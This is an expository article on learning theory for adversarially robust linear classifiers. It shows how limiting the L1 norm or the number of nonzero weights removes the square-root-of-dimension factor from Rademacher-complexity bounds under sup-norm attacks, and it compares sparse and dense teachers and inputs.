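# Weight sparsity and the number of samples needed for robustness to sup-norm attacks

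## What is robust learning under sup-norm attacks, and where does dimension enter?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Robust learning tries to train models that withstand such changes. The problem first arose in security settings such as spam filtering and malware detection, and later in image classification. A training set that is large enough to produce an accurate classifier can be far too small to produce a robust one. One proposed remedy is sparsity, which means forcing the model to use few input coordinates or keeping the total size of its weights small. Whether either constraint reduces the number of examples needed for robustness depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse, and on a short identity about linear classifiers.

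### The attack, the error and the gap

An input is a vector x of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its label y is +1 or −1. A sup-norm (or L-infinity) attack of radius ε replaces x with a vector x′, and can change all d coordinates at once, each by at most ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified this choice by the precision of sensors. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Experiments often use larger radii. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the same paper used ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, because the images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. The textbook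 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of robustness, so a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without them.

Robust error is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that an allowed attack can make it get wrong. Since x itself is one of the allowed x′, robust error is never below ordinary error. The adversary moves last. In the set-up of Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, the learner receives n unaltered training examples and fits a model, and the adversary then inspects the finished model before choosing x′. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst allowed version of each training example by minimizing

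(1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(f(x′), yᵢ) : x′ within ε of xᵢ in every coordinate }.

The inner maximum is hard to compute for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it with repeated gradient steps. For a linear model it has an exact formula, derived below.

The robust generalization gap is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training data, and it can be very large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified almost all the training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the attack caused most of the test errors. The same procedure on MNIST gave roughly 90% robust accuracy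 and a small gap.

Those figures are old, but the difficulty remains. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which robustness drops sharply partway through adversarial training, for example after the first cut in the learning rate. This opens a wide gap between robustness on the training data and on the test data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and notes that early stopping and weight averaging only partly help.

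Robust sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given robust error. Schmidt and colleagues set that error at 1% and proved that, for data drawn from two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning.

### The worst-case score of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of the score w·x. If y is the true label, 1 or −1, the product y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size measures how far the score is from changing sign. An attacker wants to make this product as low as possible.

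Write x′ = x + η, where every |ηⱼ| ≤ ε. Then

y(w·x′) = y(w·x) + Σⱼ y wⱼ ηⱼ.

Each term of the sum contains its own ηⱼ, and no constraint ties one coordinate to another, so the attacker can minimize the terms separately. The smallest possible value of y wⱼ ηⱼ is −ε|wⱼ|, reached at ηⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ). Adding up the d terms gives the identity

min over x′ of y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. This is an equality, and the amount subtracted is the same for every example. A constant added to the score would change nothing in the argument. The classifier withstands the attack on (x, y) exactly when y(w·x) is greater than ε‖w‖₁, so a correctly classified input tolerates any radius below y(w·x)/‖w‖₁.

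Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula to explain why even simple models are fragile. Their logistic regression, a linear classifier, had a 1.6% error rate on distinguishing MNIST 3s from 7s. The attack raised the error rate to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The L1 norm appears here because the attack is limited in sup norm. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) give the general version in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. An attack of size at most ε in some norm can move a linear score by up to ε times the *dual norm* of the weights. If the attack were instead limited in L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), it could move the score by up to ε‖w‖₂.

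Dimension enters through the difference between these two norms. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. Take ε = 0.1 and two weight vectors, both of L2 norm 1:

| Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm | Score lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/28 on each of 784 pixels | 1 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1 on a single pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

For any w, the L1 norm lies between ‖w‖₂ and √d‖w‖₂. The factor √d is 28 when d = 784. Limiting the L2 norm is a standard way to control a linear model, but a limit of 1 still allows an attack term as large as ε√d.

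Random noise does not have this effect. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically change by 0.1 for both vectors. The attack on the spread-out vector is 28 times stronger than random noise because it lines up all 784 small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on MNIST. Networks trained with random noise of size ε had an error rate of 86.2% on adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

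Spread-out weights lose more to the attack but also gather more signal, so how much concentration helps depends on where the signal is. Suppose every pixel carries 0.2 of evidence in the direction of its weight. The attack then reduces the spread-out classifier's score from 5.6 to 2.8 and the single-pixel classifier's score from 0.2 to 0.1, so both still classify correctly. If only one pixel carries evidence, the spread-out classifier's score is about 0.007, and the attack can flip its classification.

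Yin and colleagues tested the role of dimension by resizing MNIST images. They enlarged the images from 784 to 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2, which preserves each image's L2 norm. They also shrank the images to 196 pixels. With 1,000 training images and linear classifiers, the robust gap grew with d. To reproduce an old weight wⱼ on the enlarged image, a classifier can put wⱼ/2 on each of the four new pixels. The score and the weights' L2 norm stay the same, but their L1 norm doubles, so by the identity the attack reduces the margin by twice as much. For such a classifier, enlarging the images fourfold is equivalent to doubling ε on the originals. This pattern does not hold for every model. *Concave Certificates* (2026) built on this experiment with a convolutional network and found a larger gap at 196 pixels than at 3,136.

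### From random signs to a number of samples

The standard tool for bounding a generalization gap is Rademacher complexity. Take a class G of functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class whose values best match those signs. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

R(G) = E [ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

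A class with a single function scores 0, because that function cannot change with the coin tosses. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample scores 1. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proves general risk bounds of this kind and describes the quantity as the extent to which some function in the class can correlate with a noise sequence. Its definition differs from the one above by constants.

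For losses between 0 and 1, the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every g in G satisfies

E[g(z)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ) + 2R(G) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The expected loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most twice the complexity, plus a term that allows for an unlucky sample. The guarantee must hold for all functions in the class at once because the learner picks one after seeing the data. The random signs come from comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can multiply each difference g(zᵢ′) − g(zᵢ) by a random sign. Each of the two terms in the difference then contributes one complexity term, which gives the factor of two.

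That proof works for any function g that maps examples to values between 0 and 1. The worst loss within radius ε of an example is such a function, so the theorem applies to it directly, as Yin and colleagues point out. *Does Order Matter* (2026) uses the same step for a robust squared loss, with the constants adjusted because that loss ranges from 0 to 4.

One more step leads from losses back to scores. Choose a loss that equals 1 when the worst-case score is zero or less, equals 0 when it is at least some margin γ, and falls in a straight line between. This loss is never smaller than the robust error it stands in for, and its slope is at most 1/γ. A known inequality then bounds the complexity of the losses by 1/γ times the complexity of the worst-case scores y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The latter is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, and the bound becomes

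robust error ≤ average robust training loss + (2/γ) × adversarial Rademacher complexity + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

To turn this into a sample size, suppose the adversarial complexity is at most C/√n for some constant C. The terms beyond the training loss add up to less than a target t once

n ≥ [ (2C/γ + 3√(log(2/δ)/2)) / t ]².

With t = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and C = γ, the bound gives about 14,800 examples. If C is 28 times larger, the factor √784 from the example above, the bound gives about 1.44 million, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. The constants are too loose for planning a data set, but the scaling is useful. When C is large, n grows with C², so a factor of √d in the complexity becomes a factor of d in the number of examples.

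That number of samples is sufficient but may not be necessary. Yin and colleagues note that the Rademacher complexity of the losses also gives a lower bound, up to constants, on the largest gap in the class. But a training algorithm returns one classifier, and its gap may be much smaller.

### Three things called sparsity

Hard sparsity means that w has at most s nonzero entries. It neither implies a small L1 norm nor follows from one. The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero entry but an L1 norm of 10, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has no zeros but an L1 norm of 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the score by 1 for the first vector and by 0.04 for the second.

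Doubling w doubles its L1 norm without changing any prediction or tolerated radius. An L1 limit therefore restricts a linear classifier only when something else fixes the scale, such as the margin γ in the bound above. When the L2 norm is fixed at 1, hard sparsity limits the L1 norm to √s. With 49 nonzero weights out of 784, the attack at ε = 0.1 removes at most 0.7, compared with up to 2.8 when all the weights can be nonzero. But a small L1 norm does not imply hard sparsity. For example, a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0.001 on each of the other 783 gives an L2 norm of almost exactly 1 and an L1 norm below 1.8, with no weight equal to zero.

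People also call data sparse when each input has few nonzero coordinates, as in digit images, where most pixels are blank. Sparse inputs do not shrink the attack term ε‖w‖₁, because it does not depend on x and the attacker can change blank pixels too. If a pixel is blank in every training image, its weight has no effect on the ordinary training scores, but a nonzero weight wⱼ still lets the attacker shift the score by up to another ε|wⱼ|.

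### A small gap can hide a large error

A classifier that gives every input the same label is, as Schmidt and colleagues observe, perfectly robust on one class and always wrong on the other, because no attack can change its output. If the two classes are equally common, its robust error is 1/2. Its robust error on a balanced training set is also 1/2, so the gap between training error and error on new inputs is zero, and more data will not improve the classifier. A classifier with a robust error of zero in training and 5% on new inputs has a larger gap but makes far fewer errors on new inputs.

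Bousquet's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, divide a learned model's excess error into two parts, and the same division works for robust error. Approximation error is how much worse the best model in the chosen class is than the best possible model, and estimation error is how much worse the learned model is than the best in its class. More data can reduce only the estimation error. A tight limit on the weights also tends to reduce estimation error, but it may raise the approximation error. If the best classifier that the limit allows has 10% robust error, no amount of data can bring the learned model's robust error below 10%.

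Early experiments with L1 penalties had this problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the L1 norm of a network's first layer on MNIST, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) compared L1 and L2 penalties for linear classifiers on the 3-versus-7 task, at about 4% ordinary test error. Under attack, the error was 43% with the L1 penalty and 64% with the L2 penalty, so the L1 classifier was more robust but still poor. In Yin and colleagues' MNIST plots, the gap narrows as the L1 penalty grows. The plots omit the robust error itself, so they don't show how much of the narrowing came from a worse fit to the training data.

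## Why does bounding the L1 norm remove the square root of dimension?

An attack of radius ε lowers the score of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, so a limit on the weights controls the damage only through the largest L1 norm it permits. Yin and colleagues use this fact to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity from above and below. The attack makes both bounds depend on d through the same factor, whose size depends on which norm the learner limits.

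### The theorem

For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm of w is ‖w‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and letting p grow to infinity gives the largest |wⱼ|. Take all linear classifiers with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Let R be the ordinary Rademacher complexity of their scores on a sample of n examples, and let A be the adversarial complexity, which uses the worst-case scores y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ instead. Yin and colleagues proved that

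max{ R, c εW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ A ≤ R + εW d^(1/q)/√n,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the data, d or n.

The attack term contains the factor d^(1/q). If the learner limits the L2 norm, then q = 2 and this factor is √d. Limiting the L1 norm instead makes 1/q = 0, so the factor is d⁰ = 1 and the attack term has no power of d. Values of p between 1 and 2 give a power smaller than √d, such as d^(1/3) for p = 1.5. Limiting only the largest weight gives the largest factor, d. The lower bound contains the same factor as the upper bound, so a better proof cannot remove the √d from the L2 result.

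The lower bound is on the complexity of the worst-case scores. A loss function can flatten differences between scores, so the bound does not show that a particular learner needs more examples.

### How an attack makes random signs easier to match

Write u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ for the sum of the examples after multiplying each one by its label and its random sign, and v = ε Σᵢ σᵢ for ε times the sum of the signs. Substituting the worst-case scores into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

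A = (1/n) E [ sup over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of ( w·u − v‖w‖₁ ) ].

Without the attack, v would be zero, leaving only w·u. A fair random sign multiplied by a fixed label is still a fair random sign, so the w·u part equals R whatever the labels are.

Ordinary linear scores correlate with the coin tosses when w aligns with u. The attack adds a second source of correlation because it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every score. If more tosses came up −1 than +1, a classifier matches the majority better when its worst-case scores are low on all the examples, and large weights lower them all by increasing ε‖w‖₁. Among n tosses, the surplus of one sign is typically around √n, which becomes 1/√n after dividing by n. The attack's contribution is therefore around ε/√n times the largest ‖w‖₁ allowed.

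If ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, then by Hölder's inequality the L1 norm is at most W d^(1/q). A vector with all d weights equal to W/d^(1/p) reaches this bound, since its weights add up to W d^(1−1/p) = W d^(1/q). When p = 1, the largest L1 norm is W.

### Proof of the upper bound

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so

A ≤ (1/n) E[ sup w·u ] + (1/n) E[ sup (−v‖w‖₁) ].

The w·u part is R. For the other part, if v is positive or zero, the best choice is w = 0, which gives 0. If v is negative, the best choice is a vector with the largest L1 norm, which gives |v| W d^(1/q). Positive and negative values of v are equally likely, so the average is half of W d^(1/q) E|v|. The square of Σσᵢ has mean n, which implies that E|Σσᵢ| is at most √n. Putting these together,

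A ≤ R + εW d^(1/q)/(2√n).

The attack term here is half the one in Yin and colleagues' statement because Awasthi and colleagues noticed that positive values of v contribute nothing.

### Proof of the lower bounds

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues pairs each pattern of signs with its negative. The two patterns are equally likely, so A is also the average over such pairs. Flipping all the signs turns u into −u and v into −v. Since the limit on the weights treats w and −w alike, replacing w with −w shows that the flipped pattern contributes sup(w·u + v‖w‖₁). The average over the pair is therefore

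½ sup( w·u − v‖w‖₁ ) + ½ sup( w·u + v‖w‖₁ ).

Using the same w in both suprema cannot increase the total, and it makes the attack terms cancel, leaving w·u. This holds for every w, so the average is at least sup w·u, which proves that A ≥ R.

To bound A by the attack term as well, consider the pattern in the pair whose v is negative. Take a vector with the largest L1 norm and, if necessary, reverse its sign so that w·u is not negative. Its value is then at least |v| W d^(1/q). The other pattern contributes at least 0, because w = 0 is in the class. The pair's average is thus at least |v| W d^(1/q)/2. Khintchine's inequality guarantees that E|Σσᵢ| ≥ √(n/2), and so

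A ≥ εW d^(1/q)/(2√(2n)).

This differs from the attack term in the upper bound by a factor of only √2.

The original proof by Yin and colleagues takes another route and contains a slip. Their appendix treats the supremum of w·u − v‖w‖₁ as equal to W times the Lq norm of u − v sign(u), which is too large whenever v exceeds some |uⱼ|. For example, take d = 1, W = 1, u = 1 and v = 3. The supremum of w − 3|w| is 0, reached at w = 0, but their expression gives |1 − 3| = 2. Their upper bound still holds because it only requires that the expression be at least as large as the supremum. Their lower bounds rely on the equality, but the pairing argument proves them without it, so the theorem is correct.

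### The size of the attack term

With ε = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 10,000, the attack term in the upper bound with the constant 1/2 is 0.0005 × d^(1/q). The table gives its value for MNIST images and for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 coordinates.

| Norm limited to 1 | Power of d | Attack term, d = 784 | Attack term, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | none | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
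| L1.5 | d^(1/3) | 0.0046 | 0.027 |
| L2 | √d | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| Largest weight | d | 0.39 | 75 |

More data can make up for the difference, but only slowly, because the L2 term shrinks as 1/√n. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take 7.84 million examples at d = 784 and about 1.5 billion at d = 150,528.

### The ordinary term also depends on dimension

The upper bound consists of R and the attack term, so whether the attack makes much difference depends on how large R already is.

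Under the L2 limit, the best weight vector points in the same direction as Σσᵢxᵢ, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. If each input has L2 norm at most B, this gives R ≤ WB/√n. The bound can still depend on d, because B may grow with d. If the root-mean-square pixel value is a, the inputs have L2 norms of around a√d, and R is of order aW√(d/n). Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* that R is at least aW√(d/(2n)) for such data. The attack adds at most εW√(d/n)/2, so it increases the complexity by a fraction of at most ε/(√2a). With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the increase is at most 24%, whatever the dimension.

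For inputs like these, the √d factor is present even without an attack. The attack changes how complexity grows with d only if the inputs' L2 norms grow more slowly than √d, as can happen when most coordinates are close to zero or each image has been rescaled to L2 norm 1. For rescaled images and n = 10,000, R is at most 0.01. The attack term is 0.014 at d = 784, which exceeds R, and at d = 150,528 it is at least 19 times as large as R.

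The VC dimension, another measure of complexity, usually depends on a model's number of parameters. Yin and colleagues discuss a result by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. A measure that already grows with d in ordinary learning can therefore stay the same under attack even when a norm-based measure increases.

### The logarithm that remains under an L1 limit

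With an L1 limit, the classifier that best matches the random signs puts all of its allowed weight W on the single coordinate j where |Σᵢ σᵢxᵢⱼ| is largest. R is therefore W/n times the expected maximum of d such sums. If every pixel value lies between −1 and 1, each sum is typically no larger than about √n, but the largest of many tends to be bigger.

Massart's lemma measures this effect. Counting each sum and its negative gives N = 2d random quantities, and for any λ > 0 each quantity S satisfies E exp(λS) ≤ exp(λ²n/2). The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the N exponentials, so the expected maximum is at most (log N)/λ + λn/2. Choosing the best λ gives √(2n log(2d)), and hence

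R ≤ W √(2 log(2d)/n).

For W = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.038 at d = 784 and 0.050 at d = 150,528. The attack term adds 0.0005 to each. Moving from the small images to the large ones multiplies d by 192 but increases the whole bound by only about 31%, which 1.7 times as many examples would offset. The L1 result is dimension-free in the sense that it has no factor that is a power of d, but it still has a factor of √(log d).

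No argument can remove this logarithm for all data sets. Awasthi and colleagues construct a data set with d = 2ⁿ coordinates, one for each possible pattern of +1 and −1 across the n examples. With 10 examples, this takes 1,024 coordinates. Whatever the random signs are, some coordinate matches them perfectly, so R = W. The formula above gives a close value, about 1.2W for large n. They call so many coordinates unrealistic for most applications. Real data can also give a much smaller R. If all d coordinates were copies of one pixel, there would be only one sum to maximize, and R would be at most W/√n, with no logarithm.

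The logarithm comes from choosing the coordinate that happens to fit the signs best. In the attack term, all coordinates share the same sum of signs, so there is no best coordinate to choose, and under an L1 limit the term does not depend on d.

### Equal W does not mean equally good classifiers

The table sets W = 1 in every row, but the limits allow very different classifiers. The spread-out vector with weight 1/28 on each of 784 pixels meets the L2 limit, but its L1 norm is 28. An L1 limit must have W = 28 to include it, and the attack term is then 28 × 0.0005 = 0.014, the same as under the L2 limit. For pixel values between −1 and 1, the ordinary term is worse, at 1.07 compared with at most 0.28 under the L2 limit.

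The L1 limit therefore helps only if some classifier with a small L1 norm separates the classes with a good margin. The W this requires depends on the problem and can grow with d, which would bring d back into the bound.

The same proof covers hard sparsity, which limits the number of nonzero weights. In the upper bound, the attack term for any class of weight vectors is ε/(2√n) times the largest L1 norm in the class. Vectors with L2 norm at most W and at most s nonzero entries have L1 norm at most W√s, so √s replaces √d in the attack term. With s = 49, W = 1 and the earlier values of ε and n, this term is 0.0035 at either image size. The lower bounds also hold, since the class contains w = 0 and contains −w whenever it contains w. The same L1 bound implies that the ordinary term is at most W√(2s log(2d)/n), which again contains a logarithm of d.

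### Which penalty suits which attack

Awasthi and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks of size at most ε in any Lr norm. Such an attack lowers every score by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the L(r\*) norm with 1/r + 1/r\* = 1. The proof above goes through with this norm in place of L1. The largest dual norm under the limit ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W is W times

max{ d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 },

and the attack term is at most εW/(2√n) times this factor. For sup-norm attacks, 1/r = 0 and the exponent becomes 1 − 1/p = 1/q, as before. The factor for the most common combinations is:

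| Attack | L1 limit | L2 limit | Limit on largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup norm | 1 | √d | d |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From this, Awasthi and colleagues derive the rule that the penalty should be an Lp norm with p between 1 and r\*. If p is larger, the exponent of d is positive, and their lower bound shows that the complexity must include that power of d. The rule allows any p from 1 to 2 against L2 attacks, but only L1 against sup-norm attacks, where r\* = 1.

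The rule keeps d out of the attack term but does not determine the best penalty. When it allows several values of p, the best choice depends on the ordinary complexity and on which norm is small for good classifiers. Attack radii in different norms are also not directly comparable. A change of ε in every coordinate has L2 norm ε√d, so an L2 attack needs radius ε√d to include all sup-norm attacks of radius ε. Putting that radius into the L2 row gives an attack term of εW√d/(2√n) under an L2 limit on the weights, the same as for the sup-norm attack. For attacks measured in norms outside the Lr family, Awasthi and colleagues suggest penalizing the dual norm but leave the question to future work.

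### Limiting two norms at once

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently derived a similar upper bound at about the same time as Yin and colleagues. They limit two norms of the weights separately. For a sup-norm attack, if ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁ and every input has L2 norm at most B, their result is

A ≤ M₂B/√n + εM₁/(2√n).

This bound contains no d and no logarithm. It is consistent with the √d found by Yin and colleagues, because limiting only the L2 norm to M₂ guarantees an L1 bound no tighter than M₁ = √d M₂. Khim and Loh prove no lower bound, so their result alone does not show that the √d is unavoidable when only the L2 norm is limited.

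The two papers interpret nearly the same inequality differently. Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization error, since the extra term shrinks like 1/√n, as the ordinary one does. Yin and colleagues take their result as evidence that robust generalization can be hard. Which conclusion fits depends on whether M₁ stays fixed as d grows. If it does, the attack adds little to the bound. If M₁ grows like √d, the extra term still shrinks with n, but a learner needs d times as many examples to make it equally small.

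Khim and Loh also separate out the effect of the attack on the training loss. They use the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}, which penalizes any example whose score y(w·x) is below 1. In their bound, the robust loss on new data is at most the ordinary training loss, plus ε‖w‖₁ times the share of training examples whose worst-case score is below 1, plus the terms that shrink with n. If every training example has a worst-case score of at least 1, the middle term is zero. A bound that always adds the full ε‖w‖₁ is therefore too loose when a good robust linear classifier exists.

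### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. To make a rival class win, an attacker needs to change only the difference between its score and the true class's score. If the true class has weights a and the rival has weights b, the attack reduces the true class's lead by ε‖a − b‖₁. The worst case is the rival over which the true class has the smallest remaining lead.

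Yin and colleagues prove a bound for this setting when each class's weight vector has Lp norm at most W. With margin γ, the attack term is of order

εW K^(3/2) d^(1/q) / (γ√n).

The bound depends on d as it does with two classes, so limiting the L1 norm of each weight vector again removes the power of d. The factor K^(3/2) comes from two steps in the proof. The first bounds the complexity of the worst case over rival classes by adding up one complexity per class, which contributes K. The second splits the sample by true label, and the square roots of the group sizes can add up to √(Kn), which contributes √K. K^(3/2) is about 32 for 10 classes and about 32,000 for 1,000 classes. The number of examples needed to keep this term fixed grows as K³. But the multi-class result is only an upper bound, so this growth may be an artifact of the proof.

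Khim and Loh's multi-class bound supports that suspicion, since its attack term grows only in proportion to K. Yin and colleagues describe Khim and Loh's work as covering only two classes, but the January 2019 version includes the multi-class case. In exchange for slower growth, the bound may overstate a classifier's robust training loss. It treats the attack on each class's score separately, as if the attacker could lower the true class's score by ε‖a‖₁ and raise the rival's by ε‖b‖₁ with different changes to the input. The true class's lead then falls by ε(‖a‖₁ + ‖b‖₁), which is never less than the actual drop of ε‖a − b‖₁ and can be far more when the two classes share large weights.

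Khim and Loh suggested that a proof based on covering numbers might remove the factor of K, the number of classes. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in a set to a given accuracy. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) later used this method to bound the multi-class adversarial loss directly instead of adding up one complexity per class. Its bound for neural networks has no separate factor of K, although K can still affect the bound through the network's architecture and the limits on its weights.

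## When does the dimension come back?

The L1 bound is free of powers of d only if the limit W and the size of the inputs stay fixed as d grows. On some data, no classifier within the limit can separate the classes after the attack unless W grows with d. The size of the inputs matters because the ordinary term is proportional to the largest input coordinate.

### How large an L1 norm the data require

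Suppose we want a worst-case score of at least 1 on every example, meaning y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1. The smallest L1 norm of w that achieves this depends on how the evidence is spread over the coordinates.

If ε = 0.1 and every coordinate of every input carries 0.2 of evidence for the right label, equal weights with L1 norm W give a score of 0.2W, and the attack removes 0.1W. W = 10 is therefore enough to keep a margin of 1 after the attack in any dimension, even though every weight is nonzero.

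Now suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1 and their contributions to the score largely cancel. The best rule puts weights of size 1 on all d coordinates, but its score is only √d. When the rule is rescaled to L1 norm W, its score is W/√d, and the requirement becomes W(1/√d − ε) ≥ 1. At d = 10,000, this rule tolerates only radii below 0.01, and at ε = 0.005 it needs W = 200. If ε stays at half the largest tolerable radius as d grows, then W = 2√d, and the L1 bound again includes a factor of √d.

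A single irrelevant input coordinate can bring back the dependence on the dimension d. If its values are of order √d, the largest input coordinate is also of order √d, and √d appears in the ordinary term.

### A bound in terms of the teacher

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) replaces W with the norm of the teacher weights w\*, which generate the labels. The paper assumes that w\* labels every input correctly and that no allowed attack changes its answer. The learner picks the weight vector with the smallest norm (L1 or L2) among those whose worst-case score is at least 1 on every training example.

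The proof scales the teacher so that its own worst-case score is at least 1 on every input. The teacher is then one of the learner's candidates, so the learned vector's norm is at most ‖w\*‖. The robust training loss at margin γ = 1 is zero. The generalization bound then leaves only twice the adversarial complexity, with ‖w\*‖ in place of W, and the allowance for an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

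robust error ≤ (2/√n) B + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where B depends on the norm that the learner minimizes:

- L1: B = ‖w\*‖₁ ( max‖xᵢ‖∞ √(2 log(2d)) + ε )
- L2: B = ‖w\*‖₂ ( max‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d )

Here ‖xᵢ‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate of xᵢ. The factor of 2 comes from the proof in the paper's appendix. The main text has 1/2, which the proof does not support.

The scaling step needs every worst-case score to stay above some positive constant, which the stated assumption doesn't ensure. If some inputs come arbitrarily close to losing their label under attack, no finite rescaling brings every worst-case score up to 1, and the bound gives no guarantee. The step also limits the attack radius ε, which must be smaller than the teacher's lowest score before the attack divided by ‖w\*‖₁.

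### Four combinations of sparse and dense

Tsilivis and colleagues compare the two learners when the teacher and the inputs are each either dense, with almost all entries of ordinary size, or k-sparse, with only about k such entries. For example, if d = 10,000, k = 10 and the nonzero entries have size 1, a dense teacher has L1 norm 10,000 and L2 norm 100, while a sparse one has L1 norm 10 and L2 norm about 3.16. The factor √(2 log(2d)) is about 4.45.

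| Teacher weights | Inputs | B for L1 | B for L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | 44.5 + 10ε | 316 + 316ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 44.5 + 10ε | 10 + 316ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 316 + 10,000ε |
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |

When the teacher is sparse and the inputs are dense, the L1 learner has the smaller bound at every radius. Without an attack, its B is about 7 times smaller, so it needs about 50 times fewer examples, because the number needed grows with B². Bringing the term 2B/√n down to 0.05 takes 3.2 million examples with L1 and 160 million with L2. If d rises to a million while k stays at 10, B increases from 44.5 to only 54 for L1, but from 316 to 3,162 for L2.

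When the teacher and the inputs are both sparse, the learner with the smaller bound depends on the attack size ε. L2 has the smaller bound at ε = 0, the two are equal near ε = 0.11, and at ε = 0.5 the bounds are 49.5 for L1 and 168 for L2. Each input has only 10 nonzero coordinates, but the attacker can change all 10,000, and the L2 bound allows for weight on all of them. The crossing point depends on loose constants. Using the sharper attack term from Awasthi and colleagues, which is half as large, moves it to about 0.23.

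**Dense teacher, sparse inputs.** The L2 figure is 141 times smaller without an attack, and an attack that the teacher is robust to does not remove this advantage. Both attack terms are 10,000ε, and the teacher's score on an input with 10 nonzero entries of size 1 is at most 10, so the teacher is robust only if ε is below 0.001. Within that range, the attack adds less than 10 to either figure.

When the teacher and inputs are both dense, L2 is ahead by the logarithmic factor of 4.45. Tsilivis and colleagues expect the learners to perform about equally at larger ε, because the attack terms are the same. How large ε can be again depends on the teacher's scores. If they are around √d = 100, ε must be below 0.01, and the attack term stays under 100, which is small compared with either ordinary term.

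An L1 limit is therefore useful when some sparse rule is also robust. When the teacher is dense, the limit has to be loose enough to allow a very large L1 norm, and an L2 limit can give a much better guarantee.

### Why a smaller bound need not mean a smaller error

These comparisons are between two upper bounds, so a tighter analysis of one learner can change the ranking. Awasthi and colleagues give a version of the ordinary L1 term that replaces the largest input coordinate with the largest root-mean-square value of any coordinate over the sample. If the 10 nonzero entries of each sparse input fall at random positions, a given coordinate is nonzero in about one example in 1,000, and its root-mean-square value in a large sample is about 0.032 instead of 1.

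For a dense teacher and sparse inputs, this reduces the ordinary L1 term from 44,500 to about 1,400. L2's advantage shrinks from a factor of 141 to 4.45, which is the logarithmic factor. For a sparse teacher and sparse inputs, the L1 term falls from 44.5 to 1.4, making it smaller than L2's even without an attack. These changes come from a tighter bound on the same learners and data.

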